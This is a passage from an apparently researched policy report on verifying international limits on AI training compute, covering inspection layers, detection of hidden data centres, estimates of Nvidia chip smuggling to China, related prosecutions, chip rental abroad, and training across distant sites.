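Baker and colleagues organise their scheme into six layers: security features in the chip, network taps, power and other physical sensors, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and national intelligence. Whistleblowers and interviewed staff may notice what instruments miss. Once fully developed, each layer could verify compliance on its own. But a violator needs only one way to evade all six, so the scheme is about as strong as its defence against the easiest one. If every layer can check declared jobs but none can find hidden ones, the violator will hide its jobs.

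The layers that rely on staff need the least preparation. The verifier could meet employees regularly in person, show them in confidence what their employer has declared, and ask a narrow set of agreed questions about it. It could also accept anonymous reports and pay rewards. A secret run at a declared site would have to involve some of these people, and the teams are large. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta 529 to Llama 3, and Google DeepMind 1,254 to Gemini.

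The chance that someone reports a violation depends on how many people know about it. If 200 employees knew and each independently had a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 87%. With 20 employees, it would be 18%. The 1% is only an illustration. Nobody knows the real figure, and a state can lower it by choosing loyal people and watching them closely. As AI takes over more of the engineering, a secret project will need fewer staff.

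Inspectors can make up for immature technology if the operator gives them enough access. In principle, they could already read and classify all the code running at a site without any new device. That code may be among a government's most sensitive information, so Scher and Thiergart suggest using inspectors from neutral countries who live at the site and have little contact with home.

### Readiness and cost

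Scher and Thiergart estimated how feasible each method was in November 2024, and how long it would take to prepare:

| Method | Feasibility | Time to prepare |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's register of chip use | high | under 1 year |
| Slow links around groups of chips | high | under 1 year |
| Power patterns recorded during temporary code access | high | under 2 years |
| Accounting for chip-hours | medium | under 1 year |
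| Partial reruns on a trusted cluster | medium | 1 to 5 years |
| Secure processors beside the chips (flexHEG) | medium | 2 to 5 years |

The other two reports reach similar conclusions. Baker and colleagues think that whistleblower programmes and interviews could offer some assurance soon, but that a determined state could probably get around the technical layers until research makes substantial progress. Harack and colleagues judge that rules on data-centre computation would be unverifiable if states adopted them now, but verifiable after five years of serious effort. The agreement between the reports is weaker evidence because Scher and Miles Brundage, one of Baker's co-authors, also worked on Harack's report.

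The cost depends on how much hardware has to change. Harack and colleagues expect verification to require major investment, both in specialised hardware for data centres and in a data centre that states have verified together. If existing chips proved too insecure to report on themselves, replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, Baker and colleagues calculate. Sensors or taps outside the chip should be cheaper, but close monitoring could require one per chip, or millions in all. Using one per server rack would reduce the number but make errors larger. Research spending has been far smaller. Baker and colleagues mention $4.1 million in grants for flexHEG in 2024 and an expected $2 million to $10 million, announced in 2025, for hardware mechanisms more generally.

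There is also little practical experience. In the pilot that Baker and colleagues describe, the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the privacy-software non-profit OpenMined used security features in existing chips to run confidential safety tests on a model. The pilot did not check a compute limit, though a trusted cluster for reruns would need the same kind of confidentiality. The published code for *DiFR* and the measurements on single chips likewise test only parts of a scheme, and do not show what error rate a complete scheme would have at a working data centre.

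Koopmanschap and Barten are more confident about declared sites. Of the eight proposals they compared, seven include on-site inspectors and only three include reruns. They argue that a lower ceiling makes monitoring more expensive but not impossible, because the verifier watches every chip anyway. If doubts remain, the verifier can have the site's power cut off. A shutdown is easy to confirm from the power supply, but it also stops all permitted work at the site.

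## Computing power outside the ceiling

The checks described so far work only on computers that the verifier knows about. A developer who wants to exceed a ceiling can use an undeclared site, buy chips diverted from the legal supply chain, rent machines in a country where the limit does not apply, or link many small clusters over the internet. Most of the evidence on how often this happens comes from US chip export controls, which people have had several years and strong financial reasons to evade.

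### The task that fails first

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks. An authority has to hold monitored sites to the rules, make sure every new chip goes to a monitored site, and find existing chips that are elsewhere. They ask whether each task remains feasible as the ceiling falls.

Monitoring known sites remains feasible but costs more. Tracking new chips also remains effective because so few companies make them. TSMC of Taiwan produces almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging that AI chips need. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the fast memory, and only ASML of the Netherlands makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits. With those companies' cooperation, an authority could follow each chip from the factory to the data centre or, as a last resort, stop production. A very low ceiling might make a secret chip factory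 feasible, but the factory would still be bigger and easier to find than the data centre it supplied.

As the ceiling falls, finding hidden chips is the task that fails, because smaller sites look more like ordinary buildings and there are more buildings to check. If the authority tracked new chips perfectly, it would need to search only once, at the start, for chips made earlier. Koopmanschap and Barten found that the eight proposals they compared focus more on monitored sites than on this search. Their own analysis covers only technical feasibility, not whether the United States and China would trust each other's chip records or what anyone would do after finding a violation.

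### Finding a hidden data centre

A data centre turns nearly all its electricity into heat, so its cooling equipment can be used to detect it. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts (MW). It fits into a building of about 2,000 square metres but needs an array of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. Koopmanschap and Barten report that 43% of US commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A row of towers beside a small building therefore stands out in a satellite image.

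The table gives their description of each size of site and the largest training run a site that size could complete in a year at 40% of its rated speed.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Visible cooling equipment | Largest run in a year (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | about 100 MW | very large cooling plant | 1.2 × 10²⁷ |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | cooling towers or large chillers | 1.2 × 10²⁶ |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | air-cooled chillers, as on a hospital or supermarket | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
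| 100 | 0.1 MW | ordinary air conditioning; the site fits in a 12-metre container | 1.2 × 10²⁴ |

How well an authority can search therefore depends heavily on where it sets the ceiling. A violator would need more than 80,000 H100s in one place to exceed 10²⁷ FLOP within a year, and satellites would probably reveal a site that large. Exceeding 10²⁴ FLOP in the same time would take only a little over 80, which could run in the back of an office building.

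Electricity records have the same weakness. Unlike most businesses, data centres draw nearly constant power day and night, but so do cryptocurrency mines and cold stores. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide exceed 10 MW. An authority could visit all of them. Between 10,000 and 30,000 exceed 0.1 MW, but millions of ordinary commercial customers use about that much.

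The 10 MW figure rests on one open study by Joshua Clymer, who built a program that recognises data centres in satellite images. The program found every site above 10 MW in his sample and missed the four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. Four misses are too few to establish a lower limit for detection. The study shows that detection can work at 10 MW, but an intelligence agency with better images and informants might find much smaller sites.

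However, the estimate assumes that nobody is hiding the site. If the owner is, Koopmanschap and Barten think an authority could not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the upper end would be difficult to conceal. They stress that this range is very uncertain. Baker and colleagues expect inspectors to struggle with data centres that are underwater or have strict internal secrecy. They suggest checking building designs for rooms that could hold undeclared equipment, as nuclear inspectors do. They put more faith in whistleblowers and records of who has held each chip, because neither depends on the size of the site.

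### Chips without a known owner

More AI chips can be traced through sales records than by searching for the buildings that house them. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI has identified the sites that house about 15% of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, but has traced 15.7 million (78%) to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributes 1.12 million to China without naming the companies. The rest belong to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners.

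Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these too, leaving around a million chips unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. It is rougher than it looks, because a company whose purchases are public can still put some of its chips in a secret building, and Epoch AI has located only a small part of the chips whose owners it knows. (It looked only for the biggest sites, so a full search would find more.)

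For the same reason, Scher and Thiergart argue that an authority should track chips from production through every resale and not rely on spotting data centres. Their other reason is that as chips become more efficient, a given amount of computing needs less power, so the authority must be able to find smaller sites.

### Estimates of smuggling

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) provides the best current estimate of how many controlled chips have reached China illegally. It puts the total by the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% chance that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The central figure is about a third of all the AI compute in China at the time, about 3% of the world's, and roughly as much as xAI had.

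Epoch AI reached its estimate of smuggled computing power in two ways. The first starts with indictments and press investigations, which allege the diversion of about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI lowers this figure to account for allegations that may be false and chips that never arrived, then raises it to account for undetected smuggling, which gives about 530,000. The second starts with dealers in China, where reselling the chips is legal and dealers advertise. Epoch AI multiplies the estimated number of dealers by the volume each handles and adds an estimate for buyers who arrange their own imports, which gives about 700,000.

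The estimate of smuggled computing power depends most on how much smuggling goes unnoticed. Epoch AI's central assumption is that journalists and investigators have found a quarter of all smuggling, with a range from 10% to 80%. It bases this rate partly on how often tax evasion and corporate fraud are detected. If every allegation were true, the smuggling found so far would come to 282,000 H100-equivalents, which implies a total of about 350,000 if 80% has been found and 2.8 million if 10% has.

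Other estimates overlap with this one. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated 140,000 chips for 2024 alone, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. A ChinaTalk analyst estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents in total, with a range of 194,000 to 1.3 million. The overlap is only weak confirmation, because ChinaTalk's estimate started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI took much of its dealer method from CNAS.

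Public documents reveal only a small number of restricted chips. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, found 56 restricted Nvidia chips in half a year of purchasing records from Chinese universities and research institutes. It also traced 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. C4ADS considers these figures almost certainly far too low because it could count only chips named in documents.

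### Allegations and convictions

Courts have confirmed very little of the estimated total. The quantities in the table below come from Epoch AI, and the last column gives the status in early December 2026.

| Case | H100-equivalents | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro, an American server maker | about 141,000 | prosecutors charged a co-founder, who pleaded not guilty |
| Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company | about 111,000 | criminal investigation, no charges announced |
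| Li Ming and others, Singapore | about 5,600 | fraud case in progress |
| Hao Global, Houston | 1,776 | owner pleaded guilty |
| Sham property company, Florida | 126 | prosecutors' account |

The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases account for about 90% of the alleged diversion, and neither has reached a verdict. The Supermicro indictment concerns $2.5 billion worth of servers that went to a front company. The only amount it specifies as reaching China is $510 million worth, but it also alleges that brokers diverted to China most of the servers the front company ordered. NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China* reports the co-founder's plea.

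The Houston case is among the few that have produced both a guilty plea and a chip count. The 1,776 H100s in the plea deal equal less than 0.3% of Epoch AI's central estimate. The owner of the Houston business worked with warehouses that, prosecutors allege, replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand, "Sandkyan", before shipping the chips. Savov's *US detains two for allegedly smuggling $160 mn Nvidia AI chips* reported the plea in December 2025, along with the detention of two other men. It also noted that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had repeatedly said he had seen no evidence of diversion to China.

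In the Florida case, prosecutors told the court that a fake property business had shipped 400 A100s to China through Thailand and Malaysia. Investigators stopped two further shipments, including one of 50 H200s (Fortune, 2026). In June 2026 a federal court in California sentenced a Chinese citizen to a year and a day in prison for conspiring to export AI chips (Clough, 2026, *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*). That is a light sentence, given that one order in this trade can be worth millions.

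The newest large American case began on 1 October 2026 with the arrest of Greg Lui, who owns a computer company near Los Angeles. Prosecutors accuse him of sending more than $300 million of servers to China in 2023 and 2024 using paperwork that named customers in Malaysia and Singapore. The Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) describes one purchase of 27 H100 servers for $7.6 million. A packing list showed them going to Kuala Lumpur, but according to the indictment, one of Lui's partners soon emailed a Malaysian official that all 27 had gone to China. If the charges are true, the buyers had the servers for about two years before the arrest.

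Other governments have begun to prosecute. Taiwan indicted nine people in September over exports of Nvidia's B300, a much newer chip, according to Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*. In the United States, the Commerce and Justice departments say they have charged 17 people in six investigations since President Trump returned to office.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed's case is the hardest to interpret because the company also had a lawful business, renting data-centre capacity in South-East Asia to Chinese customers. By late 2025 it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth $4.6 billion. When Nvidia catalogued the equipment at Megaspeed's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. Epoch AI counts the missing 50,000 as possibly diverted, but assigns more uncertainty to this case than to Supermicro's because the evidence comes from journalists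 rather than an indictment.

ETV Bharat's *Chinese National Charged In Singapore Played Key Role In Megaspeed* (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, says that Megaspeed provided legal offshore capacity to Alibaba, but that some of its servers later went to a Shanghai company in breach of export controls. It also links Li Ming, the main defendant in the Singapore fraud case, to Megaspeed's decisions, though the charges against him do not name the company.

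Reuters later obtained 110 internal contract approvals that recorded $13.3 billion of deals for controlled Nvidia hardware, some involving an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore. Mint's *Inside Megaspeed's $13.3 billion AI deals* notes that the approvals do not show whether any hardware reached China, who used the computing power or whether anyone broke the law. Megaspeed says it complies with all applicable laws.

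The investigation has moved slowly. Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* sets out the two departments' own account:

- in 2024 Commerce began investigating
- in May 2025 it asked Nvidia for its sales records
- in June 2025 American and Singaporean officials inspected a Megaspeed site, and Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list

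Even then, a Malaysian subsidiary kept receiving large shipments of Nvidia chips for eight months, according to a New York Times report cited in Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*. Nvidia has argued that it had the Commerce Department's permission to supply Megaspeed.

Commerce put Megaspeed and six other companies on its Entity List only in late November 2026. Exporters need a licence to ship to listed companies, and officials presume refusal. The listing rule, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026), cites a "significant risk" of diversion but does not say that any occurred. Chris McGuire, a former official who dealt with export controls, complained that the entry lacks the designation needed to cover foreign-made chips, and most Nvidia chips come from Taiwan. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed,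 but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* says that a separate rule already covers advanced chips wherever they are made, so the gap probably affects only weaker ones. Prosecutors have also subpoenaed Nvidia, which they regard as a witness and not a target, according to The Standard's *US DOJ sends subpoenas to Nvidia for help in chip smuggling probes* (2026).

BIS has few resources for this work. CNAS (2025) found that the bureau's enforcement budget had fallen in real terms even as the government gave it many more controls to enforce after Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. ChinaTalk reports that the bureau's licence processing times have risen steeply in recent years. The delays also affect honest exporters, and the November 2026 rule on rented chips will add to the queue.

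### Rented chips

Chinese developers could rent chips abroad instead of smuggling them. According to ChinaTalk's model, rented chips supplied about a fifth of China's AI compute in November 2026, and about a third of the compute suitable for training the most advanced models. The second share is higher because rented chips are in much larger clusters than Chinese-made ones. The rented compute suitable for such training, about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, is close to what Anthropic was using at the end of 2025.

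A cap on chips did not cover remote use because it counted sales and shipments. Until the November 2026 rule, if a Malaysian company bought the chips and kept them in Malaysia, it generally did not matter who logged in to use them.

The third that is rented and the third that is smuggled can't be added together, because they are shares of different totals. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate covers only chips physically inside China at the end of 2025, when China's total was much smaller than in ChinaTalk's model.

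Renting and smuggling can be hard to tell apart from the models they produce. ChinaTalk cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, which suggests that six leading models from four Chinese laboratories bear signs of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100. The laboratories could have obtained those chips only by renting or smuggling them. A third route ran through foreign chip factories, which could make advanced chips to Chinese designs without a licence if they certified the orders themselves. BIS closed this route in the same November rule, and TSMC and Samsung have since paused some shipments to Chinese companies. ChinaTalk does not estimate how much computing power the route supplied.

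### Training across distant sites

A limit on cluster size relies on the chips for a large run having to be close together. INTELLECT-1, the 2024 project whose sites exchanged results every 38 minutes, trained a model of 10 billion parameters on about a trillion tokens, using about 6 × 10²² FLOP. The model was ten times as large as one the same company had trained over the internet a few months earlier. Larger runs may well have followed, so the size of this one is a minimum for what distant sites can do.

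INTELLECT-1 used about one eight-thousandth of the compute estimated for Grok 4. The compute used in leading runs is growing about fivefold a year, so training across distant sites can catch up only if its compute grows faster than that. Catching up would take 13 years at tenfold growth a year, and six and a half years at twentyfold.

However, a violator would only have to pass the ceiling, not catch up with the leaders. The 10²⁴ FLOP ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty is only 17 times the compute used to train INTELLECT-1, and tenfold yearly growth would close that gap in about 15 months. Under the draft, clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents need no monitoring. Five of them working together for a year could complete a 10²⁴ FLOP run, if the slow links between them didn't reduce their speed much. The run would be illegal because the draft counts linked chips as one cluster wherever they are,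 but to detect it, an inspector would have to notice occasional internet traffic between five small rooms.

A higher ceiling would not fully remove the problem. Scher and Thiergart worry that a violator could combine separate clusters of about 5,000 chips each. Twenty of these would total 100,000 chips, and each would need only about half of the 10 MW at which satellite detection becomes reliable. About 500 existing data centres have more power than that, so the violator might not have to build anything. Nobody has publicly shown that training over slow links between clusters works well on this scale. Large companies already train across several buildings, as Google did with Gemini Ultra in 2023, but they use fast private networks that would be hard to hide.

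Computing hardware can also be spread much more widely. Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer graphics cards out of their analysis but warn that training methods that need less communication between chips could bring these cards into use. Tracking them would differ from tracking data-centre chips because people own them in huge numbers and resell them freely.

### How much leakage a limit can tolerate

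The premium buyers pay for smuggled chips suggests that smuggling and rental have not met China's demand. Where Epoch AI found both prices, smuggled equipment resold for about 1.3 to 2 times what the manufacturer had charged. Part of that markup compensates smugglers for their risk, but buyers would not pay it if they could get enough chips legally. ByteDance and Alibaba's unsuccessful applications for 1.12 million H200s at their own overseas sites also suggest unmet demand. ChinaTalk calculates that approval would have roughly doubled China's rented pool.

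The shortage also shows in total capacity. Before the November rule, the research firm SemiAnalysis expected the overseas capacity leased by big Chinese cloud companies to double by 2029, to nearly 4 gigawatts. The United States should have 56 gigawatts of data-centre capacity by the end of 2026. The export controls are not the only cause of this gap, because Beijing held back legal imports for much of 2026. Still, a policy that aims to keep one country's total below another's can work even if many chips evade it.

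A ceiling that forbids any run above a fixed size could be broken with much less computing power outside it. About 800 H100s could complete 10²⁵ FLOP in a year, and that is roughly 1/800 of the H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates smugglers had moved by the end of 2025. One dealer in China described a single order of 2,000 chips. For a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in the same time, one buyer would need 80,000 H100s, or about an eighth of the smuggled total. Most of the dealers whom journalists met sold far too few for that. The Supermicro servers would have been enough, if prosecutors are right about them, but they allegedly passed through a network of brokers, which makes it less likely that a single buyer received them all.
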